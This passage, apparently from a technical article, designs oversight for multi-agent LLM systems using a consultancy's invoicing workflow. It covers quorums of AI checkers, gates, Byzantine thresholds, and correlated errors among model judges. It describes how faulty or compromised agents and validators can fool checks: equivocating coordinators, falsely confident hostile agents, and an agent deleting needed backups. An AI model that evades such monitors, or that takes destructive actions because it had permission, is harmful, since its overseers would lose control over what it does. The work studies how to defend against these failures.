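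A standby works best if the coordinator fails like Schneider's fail-stop processor, which halts in a way other processors can detect and leaves part of its storage for them to read. The copied record serves as that storage, but detection is less certain. PANDA's agents take on average about 1.6 times the ping interval to detect a crash, or 16 seconds with a ping every ten seconds. They can also declare a live agent dead. An agent that learns it has been removed announces that it is still running, but by then a replacement may have started, and two coordinators may be about to send the same invoice.

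In PANDA's chain layout, each reissued task carries a higher generation number, and agents drop messages with a lower one. The consultancy's mail software could likewise ignore a coordinator whose number is out of date. The replacement coordinator must also determine whether the invoice went out before the crash, using the check that Mansoor and colleagues run before any retry. The saved record should therefore include the approved text and its idempotency key, so that the mail service can recognise a repeated request.

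With f + 1 copies, the record survives f crashes. Appointing the replacement takes more machines if message delays are uncertain, because two groups that can't reach each other might each appoint one. Paxos and Raft, the crash-tolerant protocols that Patel and colleagues took as models, use 2f + 1 machines and act only when a majority agrees. Three machines can therefore survive one crash without appointing two coordinators.

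PANDA completed every task in its crash tests, but Laws and Nita-Rotaru don't report how often the crashed agent was the orchestrator. They also formally verified that every task eventually completes or fails, but none of the properties they verified concerns whether the answer is right. A standby that takes over the orchestrator's work also takes over its mistakes. If the first orchestrator wrongly accepted an invoice for £18,400, the replacement will find it among the completed subtasks, which PANDA leaves unchanged when it revises a plan.

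### A sole checker that judges wrongly

The central design tolerates no faults of judgement in its checker, because the checker, like an app-specialised agent, is a group of one. The client sees only what the checker releases, so a faulty checker can break safety by replacing a correct £14,800 with £18,400, or break liveness by rejecting every invoice. The sub-agents can't prevent either failure, however many there are and however good they are.

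The sub-agents usually lack the information they would need to raise an alarm. PANDA's orchestrator sends each worker its subtask and the relevant results of earlier ones, and only the orchestrator has the full record. A spreadsheet agent that receives "37 hours" can't tell that the contract covers only 20, and a mail agent that receives the wrong total has nothing to compare it with.

A sub-agent can detect a fault more easily if it can see how its work was used. Ordinary software could show the spreadsheet agent the finished letter, and the agent could report that the amount differs from the one it returned. This would expose a checker that alters correct outputs, but not one that accepts wrong outputs, because the agent would find its own figure in the letter and have no discrepancy to report.

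PANDA's mesh layout gives every agent the full record. After each subtask, the agents that drew up the plan can change it if more than two thirds of them vote for the change. In tests without faults, the mesh answered 70.0% of questions correctly and took 714 seconds for 200 tasks, while the star layout answered 66.5% correctly and took 465 seconds. Agents in the mesh also debate their answers, so sharing the record accounts for only part of the extra time.

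### Several checkers voting on one draft

The simplest way to replicate the checker is to have several checkers vote on a finished draft. A fixed program sends identical copies of the draft to n checkers. Each one votes to approve or reject it without seeing the other votes, and the program releases the draft if at least q approve.

If the program is reliable and up to f of the n checkers are faulty, the number of approvals required, q, has the same limits as with copies of a sub-agent. It has to be at least f + 1, so that the faulty checkers can't release a wrong draft by themselves, and at most n − f, so that they can't block a right one. This takes at least 2f + 1 checkers, so tolerating one fault takes three checkers and two approvals. They don't need 3f + 1 because only the program acts on their votes.

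A designer who cares more about one kind of error can choose q accordingly. In the table below, the middle columns count checkers that are always faulty. The last two columns instead assume that all checkers err independently, each accepting 20% of wrong outputs and rejecting 5% of right ones, as in the earlier example.

| Checkers | Approvals required | Faulty approvals tolerated | Faulty rejections tolerated | Wrong drafts accepted | Right drafts rejected |
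|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.8% | 0.1% |

If two checkers must both approve a draft, they accept fewer wrong drafts than a majority vote of three or even five checkers. They also reject more correct drafts, but the coordinator can often recover by trying again. Two checkers may be the better choice for a consultancy that would rather send an invoice late than wrong.

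*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) simulated panels of five validators in which the honest ones were right 70% of the time. With two compromised validators that always approved, 2.2% of bad work passed under a majority rule and 1.2% under a stricter quorum. The design also lets any one validator halt the work, which in effect requires unanimity, so a single compromised validator that always objects can stop every job.

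*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a fuller version of this arrangement for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent that needs disk space finds a folder of backups labelled "active" and decides to delete it, not realising that the database can only be restored from those backups. The usual safeguards let the command through because it is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

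In He and Yu's design, the agent must submit the exact change and a record of the evidence it used, rather than run the command itself. The control software then picks a panel of validators that run on different language models and have different roles, such as security auditor. Each validator works in a sandbox with no network access and signs a vote that includes a digest of the proposed change, a digest of the evidence and the current sequence number. A separate program, the gate, checks the signatures and carries out the change only if it has enough support. The required support rises with the possible damage, and validators in certain critical roles can veto a change.

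The digest ties each vote to one proposal. If a faulty coordinator showed each checker a different draft, the votes would be for different digests, and the gate would not add them together. The sequence number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval after the system has changed.

He and Yu tested the design on 500 invented scenarios. Excluding scenarios where the right answer was unclear, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel added a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The gate guarantees only that no change goes through without the required votes, and He and Yu point out that the validators may still approve something unsafe.

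### When the checkers have to agree

The threshold rises again if several programs act on the votes separately. Suppose a faulty coordinator prepares two invoices, one in pounds and one in euros. Either would be acceptable, but the client should receive only one. There are three checkers, and each correct one approves at most one invoice per job. The mail server sends whichever invoice has two approvals, and the accounting system records whichever has two.

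The coordinator shows the invoice in pounds to checkers A and B, and the one in euros to B and C. A and C each approve the invoice they see. B is faulty and approves both. The mail server receives the votes of A and B and sends the invoice in pounds, while the accounting system receives the votes of B and C and records the one in euros. Each invoice has the approval of a correct checker, but the client's invoice doesn't match the consultancy's books.

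Preventing this requires any two quorums to share a correct checker, which brings back the 3f + 1 threshold. If three of four checkers must approve each invoice, the two invoices can't both succeed. The same applies to the order of actions. If the consultancy cancels an invoice and sends reminders for unpaid ones, the client may receive a reminder for a cancelled invoice unless every application carries out the two actions in the same order.

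A designer can avoid the higher threshold by using one trusted program to number the actions, as He and Yu's control software does. Without such a program, the consultancy could use Yin and colleagues' design, with four inexpensive machines to put the drafts in order and three language-model checkers to judge them.

A known maximum delay also lowers the number of checkers needed. With signed messages, the checkers can then agree despite any number of faults, but an outsider who receives conflicting reports still needs a majority of the checkers to be correct to know which report to believe.

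| What the checkers must do | What acts on their votes | Checkers | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop wrong drafts | one trusted program | f + 1, unanimous | 2 |
| Stop wrong drafts and pass right ones | one trusted program | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Agree on one decision or order, with signatures and a known maximum delay | several recipients | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Agree on one decision or order, with uncertain delays | several recipients | 3f + 1 | 4 |

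Agreement also requires votes that can match. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol with 3f + 1 agents in which a decision needs signatures from 2f + 1 different agents. The agents judge scientific claims. Agents that reach the same verdict rarely explain it in the same words, so the protocol can certify only the verdict label.

Xu and colleagues also tried to certify the reasoning, using embeddings to measure how far each explanation was from the centre of the group. The filter allowed an angle of up to 0.65 radians, but a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away, and 90% of the attacks designed to evade the filter fell within the limit. Honest explanations varied more than attackers needed theirs to, so no setting of the filter could separate the two. Making the agents write in a stricter format reduced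 the variation among honest explanations twentyfold. For an invoice, having the checkers approve or reject one exact text is safer still.

### Who counts the votes

So far a trusted program has counted the votes, which moves the single point of failure from the checker to the counter. This is worthwhile because counting is much simpler than judging. A program that checks signatures and compares a total with q doesn't have to read a contract, and an instruction hidden in an invoice can't change how it counts. Engineers can test it thoroughly or prove it correct. He and Yu's guarantee still depends on the gate running on a trusted machine and its keys staying secret.

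The program that collects the votes doesn't have to be as trustworthy as the gate. In He and Yu's design, the gate itself determines which validators should be on the panel, so a compromised collector can't substitute a more lenient panel. The gate also takes the validators' public keys from its own register and ignores any that arrive with the votes.

Even simple counting rules can contain mistakes. Xu and colleagues found one in their own protocol when they ran it with eight honest agents and two faulty ones. The honest agents voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Both faulty agents voted that it supported the claim, which tied the vote at five to five, and the published tie-break rule favoured "support". The protocol then certified the verdict of the honest minority, with every signature valid. The fix was to require a lead of at least one vote, which took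 four lines of code and reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

A designer can also replicate the counter, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did with the voters between the stages of a computer. But something still has to turn the three results into the one email the client receives, and the system depends on that component.

If the application requires q signatures, the system doesn't need a separate counter. For example, a mail server could send an invoice only if it carries valid signatures from two of the three checkers. The system already relies on the mail server to send the right text, so this adds no new component that has to be trusted.

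Yin and colleagues describe the necessary proof, a certificate showing that k different members of a group endorsed the same message. The certificate can be a threshold signature, in which each member holds a share of a signing key and any k shares together produce one signature that the recipient can verify. The checkers must keep their keys or shares on separate machines, because a coordinator that held them all could approve anything by itself.

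Most mail and calendar services accept a single password or access token and cannot require several signatures. The consultancy would therefore need a small gate that holds the token, and no agent could be allowed a copy.

### DecentLLMs, step by step

Checkers can also give scores, which lets the system choose among several answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* introduced a system of this kind, DecentLLMs, in July 2025. It has no leader and works as follows:

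1. The user sends a question to every worker. Each worker writes an answer without consulting the others and sends it to all the evaluators.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer a score from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores. For each answer, every evaluator combines them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists of scores.
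4. Each evaluator sends the highest-ranked answer to the user. The evaluators all have the same scores and apply the same rule, so the user receives the same answer from a majority of them.

For a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose four sound evaluators score an invoice 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10 and a faulty one scores it 0. The mean is 6 and the median is 7. If the pass mark is 7, a system that uses the mean would reject this good invoice, while one that uses the median would accept it. With two faulty evaluators and scores of 0, 0, 7, 8 and 8, the median is still 7. If three of the five scores are 0, the median falls to 0, so the sound evaluators must be in the majority.

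DecentLLMs can rely on a majority of evaluators instead of requiring 3f + 1 because it assumes a known maximum delay. It also uses a broadcast protocol that prevents a faulty agent from sending different answers or scores to different recipients. Language models take very different amounts of time to answer, so the designer must set a long time-out or risk treating a slow worker as faulty.

On 100 multiple-choice problems, DecentLLMs chose 71 right answers. Systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it were assigned scores of 64 with a two-thirds quorum and 50 with a simple majority. The researchers didn't run those votes, but assumed that the leader always proposed a mediocre answer, ranked about a third or halfway down the list, and that the others accepted it. The evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the workers were much smaller models. The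 paper doesn't report how well a single evaluator would have done by answering the questions itself.

The evaluators took about 221 seconds to settle on an answer, however many agents were faulty. In the leader-based systems, the delay grew with each faulty leader because the group had to start another round. That comparison assumes the worst case, in which all the faulty leaders come first.

In one example, faulty evaluators joined eight honest ones, and each gave full marks to a faulty worker's answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators, but with seven it chose the faulty worker's, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The published scores show that a plain median of the evaluators' totals would have chosen a correct answer, since the best correct answers would have scored 66 out of 100 and the faulty one 39. DecentLLMs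 uses a geometric median over several criteria, which is easier to distort when the faulty evaluators are close to half the group and the honest ones disagree. Here the honest evaluators' scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100.

The consultancy could use only part of this design. It has one spreadsheet agent, so there are no alternative invoices to rank. But several evaluators could score the one invoice, and ordinary code could compare the median score with a pass mark.

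### Language models as participants in an agreement protocol

In DecentLLMs, language models produce answers and scores, and code does the rest. Three studies from 2026 tested what happens when the models have to reach agreement themselves.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these starting numbers. In each round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

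Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A program could have solved every game after a single exchange by having all the agents adopt the lowest starting number.

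Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones, and valid agreement became even rarer. Most failures were time-outs, and the groups seldom stopped on a wrong result, so the faulty agents harmed liveness much more than safety. However, these agents had to send every recipient the same message, so they couldn't equivocate.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a remedy in a similar game. It had 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, plus faulty agents, some of which pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. Before each honest agent saw the proposals, ordinary code sorted them and removed the f highest and f lowest. With f = 1, for example, the proposals 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 would become 20, 21 and 22.

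| Faulty agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten trials. The filter always removed six values from each end, so it worked even when the designer had overestimated the number of faulty agents. Without the filter, groups with six faulty agents, a number that classical theory allows for a group this size, never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

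The filter still worked with more faulty agents than the classical limit allows, which Anand and Pappas attribute to a weak attack. The faulty agents proposed extreme values, which the filter removes, but a cleverer attacker could propose values within the range of the honest agents' proposals. The task also had no wrong answer, so agents that agreed on 21 succeeded, whereas checkers that agree on £18,400 are still wrong.

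For tasks with a right answer, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (ICML 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers the question and scores its neighbours' answers itself. It then discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own and revises its answer using the rest. An agent can't gain influence by claiming high confidence, as it could in the confidence-weighted protocol from the experiments with six weak agents.

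The comparison of the two protocols used problems from a mathematics competition, with four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three hostile ones that always claimed full confidence. The honest agents were right on every problem before they communicated. Their accuracy then fell to 10% under the confidence-weighted protocol, but only to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus.

Self-Anchored Consensus was clearly better, but the honest agents would have done better still by ignoring everyone else. With four right answers among seven, a program that counted the original answers would have chosen correctly every time. It would have needed seven language model calls per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus.

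The protocol is more useful when some honest agents are weak and can learn from the others. On harder school mathematics problems, weak agents improved from 26% to 34% in a fully connected group, while strong ones fell from 81% to 78%. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* acknowledges that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong.

### Leaving agreement to ordinary code

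The models in the first two studies were small, and newer ones would probably be better at agreeing on a number. But a protocol's guarantee holds only if every correct participant follows the rules every time, so a language model that usually follows them isn't enough. A short program follows them every time and runs in a fraction of a second.

Language models can still help write that program. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent designed, coded and verified a new agreement protocol in about 24 hours, for roughly $200 of computation. Compared with the fastest existing protocol in each case, the new protocol cut average delays across six deployments by 12% when half the requests changed data and by 33% when most requests only read it. The agent also used the proof language Lean to prove the design safe, and the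 same method uncovered four previously unknown safety flaws in published protocols.

The agent's support included a library of known techniques, a reusable code framework and a set of proofs. When Burgelin and colleagues gave a general coding agent only existing code and 20 rounds of testing, it made marginal improvements, and many of its versions could stop working while most servers were still running. The proofs cover safety but not liveness, and Burgelin and colleagues conclude that the work still needs human experts. Even so, people can find and fix an error in a program before the program runs, whereas a model acting as a participant can make a new mistake in any round.

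For the consultancy, this suggests using language models only where the task needs judgement. The coordinator prepares the invoice and covering letter, and ordinary code freezes the text and computes its digest. Three checkers separately read the calendar and the contract, then sign an approval or rejection of that digest. Only the gate can send mail. Once it has two approvals, it releases the exact text and logs the release. If the coordinator crashes, a standby reads the saved record and the gate's log before continuing.

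This arrangement tolerates a crashed coordinator, any number of faulty sub-agents and one faulty checker without sending a wrong invoice, but it can send one if two checkers misread the contract in the same way.

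## Why several checkers can fail as one

Suppose two of the consultancy's three checkers overlook the clause that limits the contract to 20 hours. Both approve the invoice for 37 hours, and the gate releases it. The panel can tolerate only one wrong checker, so it fails even though neither checker has crashed, lied or broken a rule. Engineers call this a common-cause failure when the components fail together because of something they share, such as a model, a data source, a tool or a prompt.

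### Programs written separately

Protecting a system with several different checkers resembles N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. At two universities, 27 students separately wrote their own versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

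Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and these shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

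Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered only one small program. It concluded that calculations assuming independence overstate the benefit of voting, but it did not conclude that voting is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Five agent systems, working in three programming languages, wrote 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Among programs from different agent systems, there were 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. The most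 common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program, which any group could outvote, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, some of them 419 times, because two of their members were wrong on the same tests.

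### Hard drafts

Checkers can fail together without sharing a model or any data if some drafts are hard for all of them. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of wrong drafts overall, as in the earlier examples, but a fifth of the wrong drafts contain errors that are hard to spot. Each checker accepts 70% of those drafts and 7.5% of the rest, and within each group the checkers err independently.

| Checkers | Approvals required | Wrong drafts accepted, independent errors | Wrong drafts accepted, a fifth of them hard |
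|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 18.0% |

If errors are independent, a majority vote of nine checkers is ten times as good as one checker. But if a fifth of the drafts are hard, the nine are barely better than one checker and slightly worse than a majority vote of three, because a majority vote among many checkers approves nearly every hard draft. Requiring unanimity helps more, but it also rejects more correct drafts.

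The correlation between any two checkers' errors in the last column is 0.39. Language models can easily be that similar.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

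effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For k = 9 judges this gives 2.2, and it cannot exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar judges the designer adds. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, as they might over a consultancy's ambiguous contracts, so some of the 51 "errors" may be defensible readings.

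In multiple-choice tests, models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on one collection of results, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, which fits what Goel and colleagues found about judges. If checkers can only approve or reject, any two that misjudge a wrong draft will both approve it.

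The correlation varies a great deal with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reported a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of a Claude model and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while most of the other models had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts on 568 questions, reported a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model. (Other research puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at roughly 0.1 to 0.3.) A designer therefore can't take a published correlation for two model families and assume it holds for checking invoices.

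Choosing checkers from different model families may also reduce shared errors less than the drop in correlation suggests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using probes that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with a different kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

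The formula Banu used for an agent and its checker explains why. If two checkers each accept 20% of wrong drafts, they will both accept 4% of wrong drafts by chance. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 5.8 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2. The 4% remains in either case, and it grows if the checker from another family is less accurate than the one it replaces.

### Allowing for honest mistakes

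The classical thresholds count every checker outside the faulty group as correct. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, drop this assumption. In their terms a checker is honest if it follows the protocol, which means that it proves its identity, votes once, votes on the right text and answers in time. An honest checker can still be wrong, and He and Yu call its mistake an epistemic fault. Their analysis keeps f for checkers that may do anything at all and adds two more numbers:

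- e is the largest number of honest checkers that approve the same wrong draft.
- u is the largest number of honest checkers whose votes are no use to a right draft, because they reject it, abstain, time out or return a vote that doesn't match the others.

These limits are statistical, unlike f. The designer might choose e so that in 95% of cases, at most e honest checkers approve a wrong draft, and the guarantee then fails in the other 5%.

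Three conditions follow for the quorum q. A wrong draft can collect at most f approvals from faulty checkers and e from honest ones, so it can't pass if

q > f + e

The second condition, which prevents conflicting decisions, is the overlap rule from the classical protocols:

2q − n > f

It doesn't involve e, because an honest checker that misreads the contract still votes only once. Finally, a right draft can pass without help from the faulty checkers or the unusable votes if

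q ≤ n − f − u

For f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, the first condition requires at least four approvals, and the last requires two more checkers than approvals. The smallest panel is therefore six checkers with a quorum of four, which meets the overlap condition because 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 > 1. With e = u = 0, the smallest panel is the familiar four checkers with a quorum of three.

The next table gives the smallest panel for f = 1. The last column applies when a single trusted gate acts on the votes, so the overlap condition is no longer needed.

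| Honest wrong approvals, e | Unusable votes, u | Several recipients act on the votes | One gate acts on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | n = 4, q = 3 | n = 3, q = 2 |
| 1 | 0 | n = 4, q = 3 | n = 4, q = 3 |
| 2 | 0 | n = 5, q = 4 | n = 5, q = 4 |
| 0 | 1 | n = 6, q = 4 | n = 4, q = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | n = 6, q = 4 | n = 6, q = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | n = 7, q = 5 | n = 7, q = 5 |

A trusted gate reduces the number of checkers needed only while honest mistakes are rare. Once e reaches 2, keeping wrong drafts out takes so many approvals that the quorums overlap enough without the gate. The consultancy's arrangement of three checkers and two approvals is in the first row of the last column, so it cannot tolerate an honest wrong approval on top of a faulty checker.

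He and Yu mention a cruder method that counts every honest mistake as a Byzantine fault and uses 3(f + e) + 1 checkers. For f = 1 and e = 2, this method needs ten checkers instead of six, and it doesn't account for unusable votes.

The panel's reliability depends on choosing e correctly. If each of the five honest checkers in the panel of six independently accepts 20% of wrong drafts, more than two of them approve a wrong draft 5.8% of the time. If a fifth of the drafts are hard, as in the earlier table, this happens 17.0% of the time. A designer who assumed independence would therefore underestimate how often e = 2 is exceeded by a factor of about three.

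In the worst case, all the honest checkers make the same mistake. Then e = n − f and the first condition becomes q > n, which no quorum can satisfy because a panel can't cast more votes than it has members. Adding checkers that make the same mistake raises n and e together, so the condition still can't be met.

A lone checker is the case n = q = 1, where the three conditions require f, e and u all to be zero. This is less severe when read statistically, because a checker with a false-accept rate of 20% still meets the requirement e = 0 on four out of five wrong drafts, which is the same protection it gave before.

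### Why vote counts cannot establish correctness

He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on who voted and how can guarantee a correct result, unless the designer knows something more about the checkers' mistakes. The proof resembles the earlier example of two calendar agents that returned 37 and 46 hours.

Any useful rule must accept some pattern of votes, or it would never release anything. Suppose the rule releases a draft invoice for 37 hours when checkers A, B and C all sign their approval. The three may be right because the contract covers all 37 hours, or they may all have misread a contract that covers only 20. The invoice and signatures are identical in both cases, so the rule must release the invoice in both. Requiring 30 signatures wouldn't help, since 30 checkers can all misread the contract too.

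In the calendar example, the designer knew that at most one agent was wrong, so they could solve the problem by adding a third. Here nothing limits the number of wrong checkers, so the designer has to supply something from outside the vote: a deterministic test, a verifier that everyone trusts, separate evidence that the draft is right, or a justified limit on e.

If enough checkers run on the same model to reach the quorum by themselves, and there is a 3% chance that they all approve the same wrong draft, then the chance of releasing a wrong draft is at least 3%. Adding more copies of the model can't lower that minimum, although voting among them still removes random errors.

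### Separate evidence or different models

Checkers on different models can still read the same out-of-date calendar. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) counts the causes that checkers share instead of the checkers themselves. Its "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of shared causes that can affect enough checkers to decide the vote.

Suppose a draft needs three approvals from five checkers, and three of the five take the hours from the same calendar. One wrong calendar entry can then decide the vote, so the cut is 1. Adding two checkers with their own sources doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, because the three calendar readers can pass the draft by themselves. If four of the seven had to approve, a wrong calendar entry could no longer decide the vote alone, and the cut would be at least 2. The consultancy could instead replace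 one of the calendar readers with a checker that uses another source.

The count is only as accurate as the designer's list of causes. Two checkers that call different services appear to have separate evidence, but if both services turn out to query the same database, the cut for a unanimous pair falls from 2 to 1. Discovering a shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it, so He and Yu treat any unknown dependency as shared.

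In a simulation illustrating the idea, three checkers judged unsafe proposals after a fault had corrupted one source of evidence. The last two columns of the table give the cut when two approvals are enough. The first of these columns accounts for shared evidence, and the second also accounts for a shared model.

| Panel | Unsafe approvals, 2 of 3 | Unsafe approvals, 3 of 3 | Cut, evidence only | Cut, evidence and model |
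|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% | 1 | 1 |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

No language model took part in He and Yu's simulation, so it does not show that separate evidence matters far more than different models. The simulated checkers were random draws that failed with a preset probability once the fault reached them, and the "three models" were three labels. The simulation also left out any fault shared by all copies of a model. Such a fault could reach all three checkers in the third row, which is why the last column gives a cut of 1 there. The simulation confirms that the program behaves as its formulas predict, and the advantage of separate evidence is already built into those formulas.

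An advantage that large still makes sense for this fault. If all three checkers read the corrupted source, each is likely to be misled. If only one reads it, an unsafe proposal passes under 2-of-3 voting only when another checker makes an unrelated mistake. Checkers using the same model also disagreed in 91% of the simulated runs when they had separate evidence, compared with 26% when they shared evidence. Disagreement can alert the coordinator that something is wrong with a source.

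He and Yu specify a test for real models, with 120 tasks and three sources of evidence for each, but they report no results from running models on it. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network traffic and the database's own status both show activity. A checker that reads the network traffic or the database's status has a reason to object, whichever model it runs on.

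For the consultancy, the two kinds of variety protect against different mistakes. A missing calendar entry misleads every model that reads the calendar, but a checker that reads the client's email confirming the hours may notice the gap. Every checker has to rely on the same contract, so the only protection against misreading it is a different reader, either another model or a person. Separate sources can also disagree when the invoice is correct. The client may write "about 35 hours" when the calendar has 37, and a checker that rejects correct invoices over such differences raises u.

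### Measuring e

In principle, e is simple to measure. A tester gives the whole panel drafts known to be wrong and counts how many checkers approve each one. If no more than two honest checkers approve the draft in 95% of cases, e is 2 at that level of confidence. To allow for sampling error, He and Yu recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the measured value.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented numbers for seven checkers and f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2. Excluding a wrong draft then requires a quorum of all seven, but a right draft is guaranteed only four approvals, so no quorum works. A mixed panel has e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five satisfies all three conditions. He and Yu haven't measured e for a real panel, which is difficult for several reasons.

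Joint failures are rare in a good panel, so estimating their rate takes a large sample. If a tester tries 100 wrong invoices and never sees more than two honest checkers approve the same one, the true rate of three or more such approvals could still be as high as 3%. With 500 wrong invoices the limit is 0.6%, and the tester would need about three million to support a claim of one in a million. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures at the reliability life-critical software requires.

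The correlation between pairs of checkers is not enough to calculate how a whole panel will fail. Both panels below have three honest checkers, and the columns give the outcome for 100 wrong drafts.

| Checkers that wrongly approve | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 drafts | 60 drafts |
| One | 0 | 30 |
| Two | 30 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 10 |

In both panels, each checker approves 20 of the wrong drafts, and any two checkers both approve 10 of them, with a correlation of 0.375 between the two. If two approvals are enough, panel A passes 30 wrong drafts and panel B passes 10. If all three checkers must approve, panel A passes none and panel B still passes 10. Kohli's formula gives both panels 1.7 effective votes because it uses only the correlation between pairs.

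Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, pairwise statistics never determine how often all of them fail together. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, so its uncertainty range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

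Chen also found essentially no joint failures on 79 science questions when the models chose from a list of answers, but all of the models were wrong on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own answers. Because the form of the question matters, a tester should present drafts exactly as the checkers will receive them in use.

Somebody also has to know which drafts are wrong. If the person who labels the test invoices misreads the same clause as the checkers, the shared mistake will count as agreement on the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution: ask the checkers about both a claim and its opposite. A checker that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong once. If two checkers each accept both claims, they share an error that the tester can count without knowing which claim is true.

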